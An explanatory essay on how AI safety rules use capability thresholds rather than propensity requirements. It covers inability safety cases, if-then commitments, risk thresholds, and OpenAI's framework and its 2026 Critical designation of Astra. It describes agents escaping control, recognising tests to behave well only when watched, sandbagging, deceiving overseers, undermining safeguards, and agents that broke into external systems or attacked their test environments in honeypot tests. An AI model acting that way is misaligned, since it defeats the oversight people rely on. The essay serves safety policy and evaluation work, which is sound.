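# Capability thresholds in place of propensity requirements in AI safety standards

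## What is the difference between a capability and a propensity?

Companies and governments have begun to write safety rules for the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these rules use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as being able to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. When a model reaches it, the developer takes on extra duties, such as tighter security or limits on who may use the model. Few rules attach comparable duties to a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and how often, when it could act in several ways. For a model that acts on its own, its affordances also matter, meaning what its surroundings let it do.

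### Three properties of one coding agent

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and see the results. Suppose an online shop uses one to work on its order system, and the agent might delete the database that holds the orders.

The agent's capability is what it can do when someone gives it the task, a good prompt and the right tools. The usual definition comes from two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. As *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) restates it, a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". With "tried" in quotation marks, the definition doesn't require the agent to have a will. In the shop, the only question is whether the agent's commands would erase the database if they were aimed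 at that.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it "tends" to do. Suppose an update to the shop's database fails halfway. The agent could stop and ask a human, restore the last backup, or wipe everything and rebuild from scratch. Its propensity to wipe is the share of such cases in which it chooses that option. Propensities need not be sinister or dramatic. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so it produces poor allocations although it could produce the best ones.

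In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper from the testing organisation Apollo Research, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues define affordances as the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that an agent may know how to write and answer emails but cannot use that ability without access to a mail system. The shop's agent has the relevant affordance if its login has permission to delete.

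Each property can change while the other two stay fixed:

- **Affordance.** The shop's administrator withdraws the delete permission. The model is the same model, with the same skills and the same habit of wiping after a failed update, but the command now returns an error.
- **Propensity.** The developer retrains the model to ask before any destructive step. It still knows the command and still has the permission. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same pattern in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that usually refused requests for harmful content and yet produced it when users found a way round the refusal.
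- **Capability.** A new version of the model understands an obscure database system that defeated the old one. It reaches for the wipe as often as before, with the same login, but attempts that used to fail now succeed.

An agent can sometimes enlarge its own affordances, so Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it can obtain from its current position. If the shop's agent has no delete permission but can read a file containing the administrator's password, deletion is a reachable capability but not a contextual one. An administrator who checks only the permission settings will miss this. *The Loss of Control Playbook* adds that a more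 advanced system might manipulate a poorly informed user into granting it access.

### Two kinds of test

In a capability test, testers give the model every advantage and record its best performance. To find out whether the agent can delete a database, they build a dummy one, tell the agent to delete it, provide the manual, allow many attempts, and perhaps train the model further on similar tasks. This effort, called elicitation, is meant to bring out abilities that a casual trial would miss. A few clear successes are enough to establish that the ability exists.

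A propensity test measures how often a model behaves in a certain way when it has a choice. For example, testers might give an agent a routine repair job, make an update fail, leave the agent several ways to proceed, and run the test many times. If they add a tempting but forbidden shortcut, the test is called a honeypot test. The resulting rate applies only to the situations tested, since an agent that never wipes a database without time pressure might do so under a deadline.

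*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and non-profits, drew this distinction early on. They proposed that developers test both how capable a model is of causing extreme harm and how strong its propensity is to do so. They called the propensity tests alignment evaluations and expected them to be harder to build, because a developer needs assurance that the model will behave well across a very wide range of settings.

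Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about what it would do are a poor guide to what it does as an agent. A tester could, for example, describe the failed update in a paragraph and have the model pick an answer. Such a questionnaire states the relevant facts in a few lines and offers two or three options, whereas a working agent has to find those facts in files, emails and logs, and can take almost any action its tools permit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question open, but their argument is still a good reason to count actions rather than answers when both are available.

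Capability tests have received most of the attention. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes a general definition of evaluation that mentions only tests that give "early warning when a model is approaching a capability threshold". The paper argues that agents need a broader check of whether the system behaved correctly over time and under uncertainty.

Capability and propensity are sometimes hard to separate. Shevlane and colleagues list deception as a dangerous capability and describe the skills it involves: making up believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect the listener, and keeping track of what to withhold. But successful deception takes both ability and inclination. A model with all of these skills may never use them, and a model that habitually covers up its mistakes may do it so clumsily that everybody notices. Test scores also mix the two. Romero-Alvarado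 and colleagues note that a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate will probably do badly at persuasion tasks, and a tester could easily read that low score as inability. Incompetence can also look like propensity. If the shop's agent wipes the live database because it mistook it for a test copy, the log records the deletion but not the mistake behind it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who also offer a formal model of propensity, tried to limit the problem by writing test questions so easy that ability should hardly affect the result.

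### Expected harm

A simple product shows how the properties combine:

*expected harm = opportunities × propensity × chance of success when tried × severity*

Opportunities are the occasions on which the model could attempt the harmful act, and their number depends largely on the model's affordances. Propensity is the share of those occasions on which the model attempts the act. Capability determines how likely an attempt is to succeed, and often how severe the harm is, since a more capable model can do more damage in a single attempt.

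Suppose two coding agents each do a million jobs in which they could delete a shop's database. The weak agent often tries to delete it but usually gets the command wrong, and when it succeeds, the shop restores a backup and loses a day's orders. The strong agent almost never tries, but when it does, it nearly always succeeds and deletes the backups as well.

| Invented figures | Weak agent | Strong agent |
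|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Propensity | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of success when tried | 20% | 95% |
| Severity of one success | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm | $1,000,000 | $95,000 |

The weak agent does more than ten times as much damage as the strong one, but a rule based only on ability would single out the strong one. Suppose the rule-maker knows nothing about propensity and cautiously assumes that each agent attempts deletion every time. The expected harm is then $1 billion for the weak agent and $95 billion for the strong one, which reverses the ranking.

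That cautious assumption comes from Shevlane and colleagues, who proposed as a rule of thumb that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses the model as a tool. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and users did not intend. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and at that scale severity far outweighs the other terms. Even in the invented example, the strong agent becomes the worse of the two once a single success costs more than about $1.05 million. Under misuse, the user supplies the bad intention, so the only propensity left to measure in the model is how often it complies. But for a model that met their test, Shevlane and colleagues also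 wanted very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that it would behave as intended.

The product is a simplification. Its terms are correlated, since companies tend to give more capable agents more access, and an average propensity hides the settings in which the rate is far higher. But the product does show which term a remedy changes. If the shop's administrator removes the delete permission from 95% of the weak agent's jobs, expected harm falls from $1,000,000 to $50,000 without any change to the model.

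### Which rules bind

Such a measure is a safeguard, meaning anything that lowers the chance of harm from a capability. Other safeguards include refusal training, monitoring and classifiers (smaller programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs). A threshold determines when a developer must act, and much of the required action is putting safeguards in place. These requirements appear in several kinds of document, which differ considerably in legal force.

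A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, shows what one can look like. It is written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, with blanks to fill in. A developer can rewrite its own framework, and has to follow it only where a law or contract requires it to.

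A statute binds everyone within its scope. The main example here is the European Union's AI Act. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It currently identifies these models by the amount of computation used in training. The Act is vague about how developers should meet these duties.

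In July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that fills in the detail of the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance by other means, and the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets companies rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. But it connects the "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators assume a company complies with the Act, with a harmonised European standard. CSET therefore slightly overstates the effect of signing when it writes that following the Code brings this presumption.

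A technical standard is a specification that a standards body agrees and publishes. It is also voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. Codes can grow into standards. For example, the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is meant to feed into a global standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. One provision limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires. In the shop, an agent that only repairs order pages would therefore have no permission to delete orders. This provision restricts the agent's affordances, however capable or well-behaved it is.

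The harm a model does depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, and what its surroundings allow. Rules about propensities are much rarer than rules about capabilities because most rules use capability as a proxy for propensity. Under these rules, extra duties begin when a model becomes able to do serious harm, and not before, whatever its tendencies.

The EU Code requires companies to consider propensities and affordances when they look for sources of risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives a tendency to state falsehoods as fact as an example of a propensity, and access to tools as an example of an affordance. CSET reports that the risk tiers companies define to decide whether a model is safe enough to release must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities.

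## Why do AI safety rules set thresholds on capabilities?

Researchers and companies have given five main arguments for attaching extra duties to a model's capabilities rather than to its propensities or to an estimate of the harm it will do. The arguments range from a point of logic to administrative convenience, and they don't all support the same kind of rule.

### Inability

The simplest argument is that if a model has no chance of succeeding, the product for expected harm is zero however often it tries. A coding agent that can't write a working delete command is no danger to the shop's orders, even if it tries to delete them every night. This is an inability argument. The model is safe because it couldn't cause the harm even if it tried, so nobody needs to find out what it is inclined to do.

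Developers make this argument in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes three alternatives to arguing inability. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm if left alone, but relies on measures such as monitoring to stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will behave as intended even though it could do harm, which is a claim about propensity. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of a credible AI adviser. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls inability the simplest and best understood argument, and says that developers largely relied on it at the time.

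As Clymer and colleagues set it out, the argument has six premises:

- A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, has worked out how users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained them.
- The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the real thing. A model that fails them could not carry out the harmful plans either.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after extra training on them.
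- That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will not gain the ability later, while it is in use.
- The red team is good enough at finding harmful plans to compete with real attackers and with the model.

Goemans and colleagues work through an example about cyberattacks, starting with those that demand the least skill, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In one scenario, a model helps a technically minded non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. If the model doesn't help the non-expert match the apprentice on these tasks, and the tasks resemble real attacks closely enough, the developer can rule out that scenario. Developers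 can't set tasks for kinds of attack that nobody has foreseen, so Goemans and colleagues rely on watching for such attacks after release and revising the safety case if one appears.

The logic is sound, but the premises hold only if the tests find the upper limit of what the model can do. When a model fails a test, that proves only that these testers didn't bring the ability out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that tests therefore give a lower bound, and that testers have to be better at finding dangerous abilities than attackers are. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams probably won't find the best scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. A developer would have to argue that improvements in scaffolding will be small, or that it can notice them in time and test again.

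Missing affordances are a weak basis for the argument too, since a highly autonomous system could obtain them, as *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes. A developer must also distinguish inability from unwillingness. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system is supposedly incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" because training makes it refuse. But refusal is a propensity, and someone who can retrain the model may be able to remove it.

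Even a perfect inability argument holds only while the model lacks the ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects that if progress continues, models will cross the dangerous thresholds, and developers will then have to argue that the models won't use their abilities to do unacceptable harm. An inability argument is a good reason to spare a model precautions against harms it can't cause, but not to ignore its propensity for harms that take little ability, such as deleting a shop's database.

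### Timing

Capability thresholds also give developers time to prepare. If abilities grow from one model to the next and developers keep testing for them, a rule can require safeguards before anyone gets hurt.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) is the main statement of this idea, which he had helped to develop the year before. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The imagined attacker has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model reaches the tripwire,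 the developer may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined attacker from getting this advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

The ideal test of this tripwire would have novices make and release real weapons, so nobody can run it. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. If a model does badly on those, it probably can't replace an expert adviser. Because the tests are easier than the real task, a developer can leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest the tripwire is near.

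Companies had begun to write such commitments in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, traces the practice to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a primer by METR. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper summarises the early policies:

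- **Anthropic** defined AI safety levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model that substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe would need stronger security and stronger protection against misuse.
- **OpenAI** rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that rating was high or below.
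- **Google DeepMind** defined "critical capability levels" and listed possible safeguards, but left the choice of safeguard for each level to be made case by case.

All three policies provided for a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. *Coordinated Pausing*, another early proposal, went further and called for all developers to pause certain work whenever one of them discovered sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

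Capability thresholds appeal to people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect them soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who expect them late or not at all can expect companies to do little more than testing in the meantime. Thresholds also give a company a timetable for preparing safeguards. Anthropic, for example, reported that several teams had to expand hiring greatly to have the safeguards for its third safety level ready in time.

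The timetable works only if the warning comes early enough. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies the underlying assumption that there is a large enough gap between the first signs of a dangerous ability and the ability itself. If one training run can cross the whole gap, the warning comes too late. Competition adds to the problem because it gives each developer a reason to go as close to the threshold as it can. The LessWrong post *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* includes the objection that developers would race to the brink and hope they could stop there. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) recommended commitments triggered by "red-line" capabilities.

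Karnofsky acknowledges that the approach has limits. He doubts that tests will ever completely rule out a tripwire capability, and he expects voluntary commitments to give way under commercial pressure. He also thinks the approach works better for a few discrete catastrophes than for harm that builds up through many small incidents.

The trigger in an if-then commitment does not have to be a capability. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that companies should pause because models have now shown such behaviour or come close to it. One could equally conclude that the trigger was too loose, since it does not distinguish a clumsy lie in a test from a serious plot. But a tighter version could specify the behaviour, the setting and the rate. Capabilities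 have the advantage of being easier to forecast. The next model in a series usually keeps its predecessor's skills and adds to them, whereas retraining can make a propensity stronger or weaker.

### Capability as a proxy for risk

Rule-makers ultimately care about risk, and other industries often limit it directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI companies should have similar limits. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

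Some researchers prefer risk thresholds to capability thresholds in principle. A capability threshold can single out an ability that turns out to be harmless, or permit far more danger in one field than in another. A risk threshold can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for every field. Setting one in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

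The trouble is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why models fail, and the relevant knowledge is scattered. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about likely attackers. A company can also exploit the uncertainty to produce a conveniently low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a division of labour, which also includes thresholds for compute, the amount of computation used in training:

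| Threshold | Strength | Weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Easy to measure, even early in development | Very imperfect proxy for risk | First filter for closer scrutiny |
| Capability | Easier to evaluate than risk, and a better proxy for it than compute | Leaves out other causes of risk | Main trigger for safeguards |
| Risk | Concerns the harm itself | Estimates are unreliable | Helps to set capability thresholds, and informs decisions without settling them |

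To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, a company needs a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 rise in the yearly chance of a large biological attack. Suppose also that 50 people a year would seriously attempt one with an AI model's help, and that none of them could succeed without it. The AI model may then give each of them at most about a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. If only five people would try, the limit rises to about 1 in 5,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a capability threshold requires a risk estimate, and how much that estimate depends on the number of people who would try, which nobody knows well. Koessler and colleagues complain that companies mostly ask whether an ability could lead to disaster and neglect how likely that is.

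Propensity enters the calculation when a model acts on its own. The number of attempts then depends on the model's opportunities and propensity, whereas under misuse it depends on people. Koessler and colleagues name several factors that matter besides capability, such as how many malicious people there are, how able they are and how well society is prepared, but none of these examples is a tendency of the model. To set a threshold for autonomous harm by their method, a company would need to estimate the model's propensity or assume the worst. Using capability as a proxy still requires a judgement about propensity, but the company can make it once, when it sets the threshold.

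### Agents that cannot be safely tested

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, makes a more radical argument. It concerns long-term planning agents, which make plans and prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward.

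Michael Cohen explained the reasoning on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024. A sufficiently advanced reward-maximising agent will be very good at keeping its reward high. Humans might interfere with the reward or switch the agent off, and the surest way to prevent this is to remove their ability to do it. An agent that could escape human control would therefore probably try.

Testers who want to know whether an AI agent would try to escape face a dilemma. If they give it a real opportunity, the agent may take it. If they give it a fake one, a capable agent may recognise it as fake. The agent would then have every reason to behave well, because it has to pass the test before anyone deploys it. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes this dilemma as central to the problem in its notice of the article (2024). Cohen expects fake opportunities to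 work on agents that can't recognise them and then suddenly stop working. Years of encouraging results on weaker agents would not show how the first agent to recognise the test would behave.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 agents would try to escape if they could, and that a propensity test catches nine in ten of these harmful agents when they don't recognise it. The 900 harmless agents all pass, along with 10 harmful ones, so an agent that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being harmful. If the harmful agents recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, 55 of them pass, and the chance rises to about 5.8%. If they always recognise it, all 100 pass, and the chance is 10%, the same as before the test. Passing is then no evidence that an agent is safe, however often the test is repeated. Failing would still be evidence that an agent is dangerous, because a harmless agent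 has no reason to fake a failure.

At least one model has already shown this kind of recognition, called evaluation awareness. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reproduces a case from Apollo Research in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided against misbehaving. The model revealed this by writing down its reasoning, which a more careful agent might avoid. The case shows that good behaviour in a test can depend on knowing that it is a test, though it doesn't show that Claude 3.7 would have misbehaved elsewhere.

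Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax these restrictions once researchers know how to make such agents safe. He accepts that they would also stop some harmless agents, but thinks the danger justifies this.

The argument assumes an agent that has a reason to misbehave and can tell a test from reality. Cohen expects tests with fake opportunities to work for a while on weaker models, so the argument gives no reason to neglect the propensities of models below a capability threshold. The argument also casts doubt on capability tests, because an agent that can pretend to be harmless can presumably pretend to be incompetent, which is called sandbagging. Cohen's proposal partly avoids this problem, since regulators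 would also look at how the developer trains the agent and how much compute it uses, neither of which the agent can fake, though he admits that compute is a crude measure. But his proposal would ban building the agent, whereas a typical if-then commitment lets the developer build the model, test it and add safeguards. The article in *Science* therefore supports ordinary capability thresholds less than it seems to.

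### Ease of administration

A rule also has to work for people who don't trust each other. A capability test can have a clear pass mark, and an outsider can repeat it. The funder Open Philanthropy reports that the British and American AI safety institutes used outside test sets, including Cybench for cyber skills, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. People who disagree about what good values are, such as whether a model should obey its users or refuse more often, can still agree on whether it broke into a practice server. OpenAI tracks a risk under its framework only if the risk is measurable.

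On which harms to include, the Frontier Model Forum writes that countries generally recognise the extreme risks in these frameworks, whereas cultural differences may shape how people see other AI risks. For example, few governments would dispute that help with making a nerve agent is dangerous, but they might well disagree about whether an AI agent that reports its employer's fraud to the police has behaved well.

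The advantage of capability tests over propensity tests is smaller than it looks. Outsiders can repeat a propensity test too, if they have the model and the test environment, and some propensities, such as whether an agent asks before deleting orders, can be checked without settling any deep question about values. It is harder to decide whether the test resembles the situations the agent will meet in use. Capability tests are also far from settled. Open Philanthropy, which has funded many of them, warns that they are not on track to play the role people expect.

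The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, also makes a modest case for capability thresholds. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares compute, risk and capability thresholds much as Koessler and colleagues do. It adds outcome thresholds, which start from an intolerable result and depend on whether the model would uniquely enable someone to bring it about. The Forum calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk" and warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system after release. It defends them as a compromise because they are closer to harm than compute thresholds and easier to measure than risk.

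In the frameworks that the Forum surveyed in June 2025, a model that crosses a capability threshold must then meet a standard for release or further training. Whether it meets that standard depends partly on how well its safeguards work. When the safeguard is refusal training, the developer must measure how often the model still complies with requests it should refuse when someone tries hard to make it, which is a propensity. Red teams already test this for misuse, but the Forum wrote that established methods were lacking for assessing autonomous behaviour that conflicts with human intentions.

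## How do developers' frameworks apply capability thresholds?

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, describes each step from choosing a risk to approving a release. It covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies.

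### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tests most closely for what it calls Tracked Categories. A capability becomes one if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The path leads to harm on the scale just described.
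- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 or thereabouts.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can stop it once it has begun.

Three areas qualify under this version of OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the criteria.

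OpenAI tracks only measurable risks, and it counts a risk as measurable only if a capability test can track it. This rule favours capabilities by definition, however good propensity tests become. Even if researchers could measure exactly how often a model lies to its supervisors, that alone would not make lying a Tracked Category, because the result would be a rate of behaviour and not a level of ability.

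### From a test score to a release

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | What High triggers | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, in creating a known threat | High-standard security, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention |
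| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | High-standard security | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

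Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. It decides in advance which scores would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, it can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out the capability. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group then judges whether the model has reached the threshold based on all the evidence, not just the test scores.

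To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the highest settings and the best available scaffolding. Even so, it treats the result as a lower bound. This approach makes sense for misuse, but it removes one propensity, the tendency to refuse, before OpenAI measures anything.

If a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to go ahead, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

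Approval requires that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which OpenAI doesn't quantify. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the new version's clearer structure but objects that the framework specifies no level of assurance for safeguards and so isn't much of a commitment. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

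### Where propensity enters

OpenAI keeps a second list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that fail one or more of the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI defines two of these as "ability and propensity". One is sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The other is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in the code meant to restrain the model.

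OpenAI's framework lists only "potential" responses to sandbagging and to undermining safeguards. If a model sandbags, OpenAI would find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Either way, it would use the discovery of a propensity to correct a capability measurement. If a model that is already High or Critical in a Tracked Category tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI would require safeguards that hold up against that tendency. The framework attaches no consequence to finding the same tendency in a model below High.

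A third Research Category, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The potential response to it is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category. In the main table, however, only cybersecurity triggers these safeguards at the High level. A model that is High in biology would apparently need a report on misalignment, but the table sets no standard for that report to meet. The forum post also criticises the limit to cybersecurity, although it considers the treatment of misalignment much better than the old framework's single sentence on alignment.

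Appendix C.2 describes what a developer could argue in such a report. It offers five claims:

| Claim about the model | Possible evidence | What the claim concerns |
|---|---|---|
| It can't carry out tasks autonomously | Tests of long-range autonomy | Capability |
| It applies human values in new situations | Red teams that try to provoke harmful actions, and a clean record in past use | Propensity |
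| It follows instructions, including vague ones, and these rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests without, for example, attempts to escape a container | Propensity |
| People and other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions | Red teams that train a hostile agent, or pose as one, and count how often monitors catch it | Safeguards outside the model |
| It lacks the permissions or connections to do the harm | Attacks on the restrictions, and tests of whether the model can bypass easier versions of them | Affordances |

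These claims largely match the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments that Clymer and colleagues distinguished. OpenAI would have to cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of these claims. A report could therefore rest entirely on monitoring and restricted permissions, without any claim about what the model tends to do, which is reasonable if the restrictions work.

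Neither claim about propensity sets a passing score. The claim about values requires "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming (covertly pursuing unintended aims while appearing to comply). OpenAI describes the appendix as illustrative and says many of the techniques need more research. The examples apply only to models at the High level.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026, to Astra, the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments.

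OpenAI tightened security around Astra by isolating test environments, reducing network access and strengthening the encryption of the model's weights. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and could trigger an interruption.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other jobs remained on hold. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also still waiting. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The Critical threshold did not trigger that two-week pause, which followed the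 July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated Astra as Critical, using the definition from version 2. It gave several pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training.
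- OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol with far less text, and along the way it found and used two "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers didn't know about.
- In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a web page, and ran commands on the computer.
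- It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

The last two results are the most relevant to the threshold, which concerns hardened real systems. The definition also requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, or new attack strategies devised from a high-level goal. OpenAI does not show in the post how one browser and one operating system count as "many", so its designation involved some judgement. That judgement was at least cautious, since the designation required more precautions.

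Once Astra counted as Critical, OpenAI had to address both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, so it also considered evidence about propensity. In tests where users tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also ran honeypot tests with very hard or impossible tasks, where the model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI presented these results together with monitoring that can stop the model, but did not say what rate of attempts would have prevented a release.

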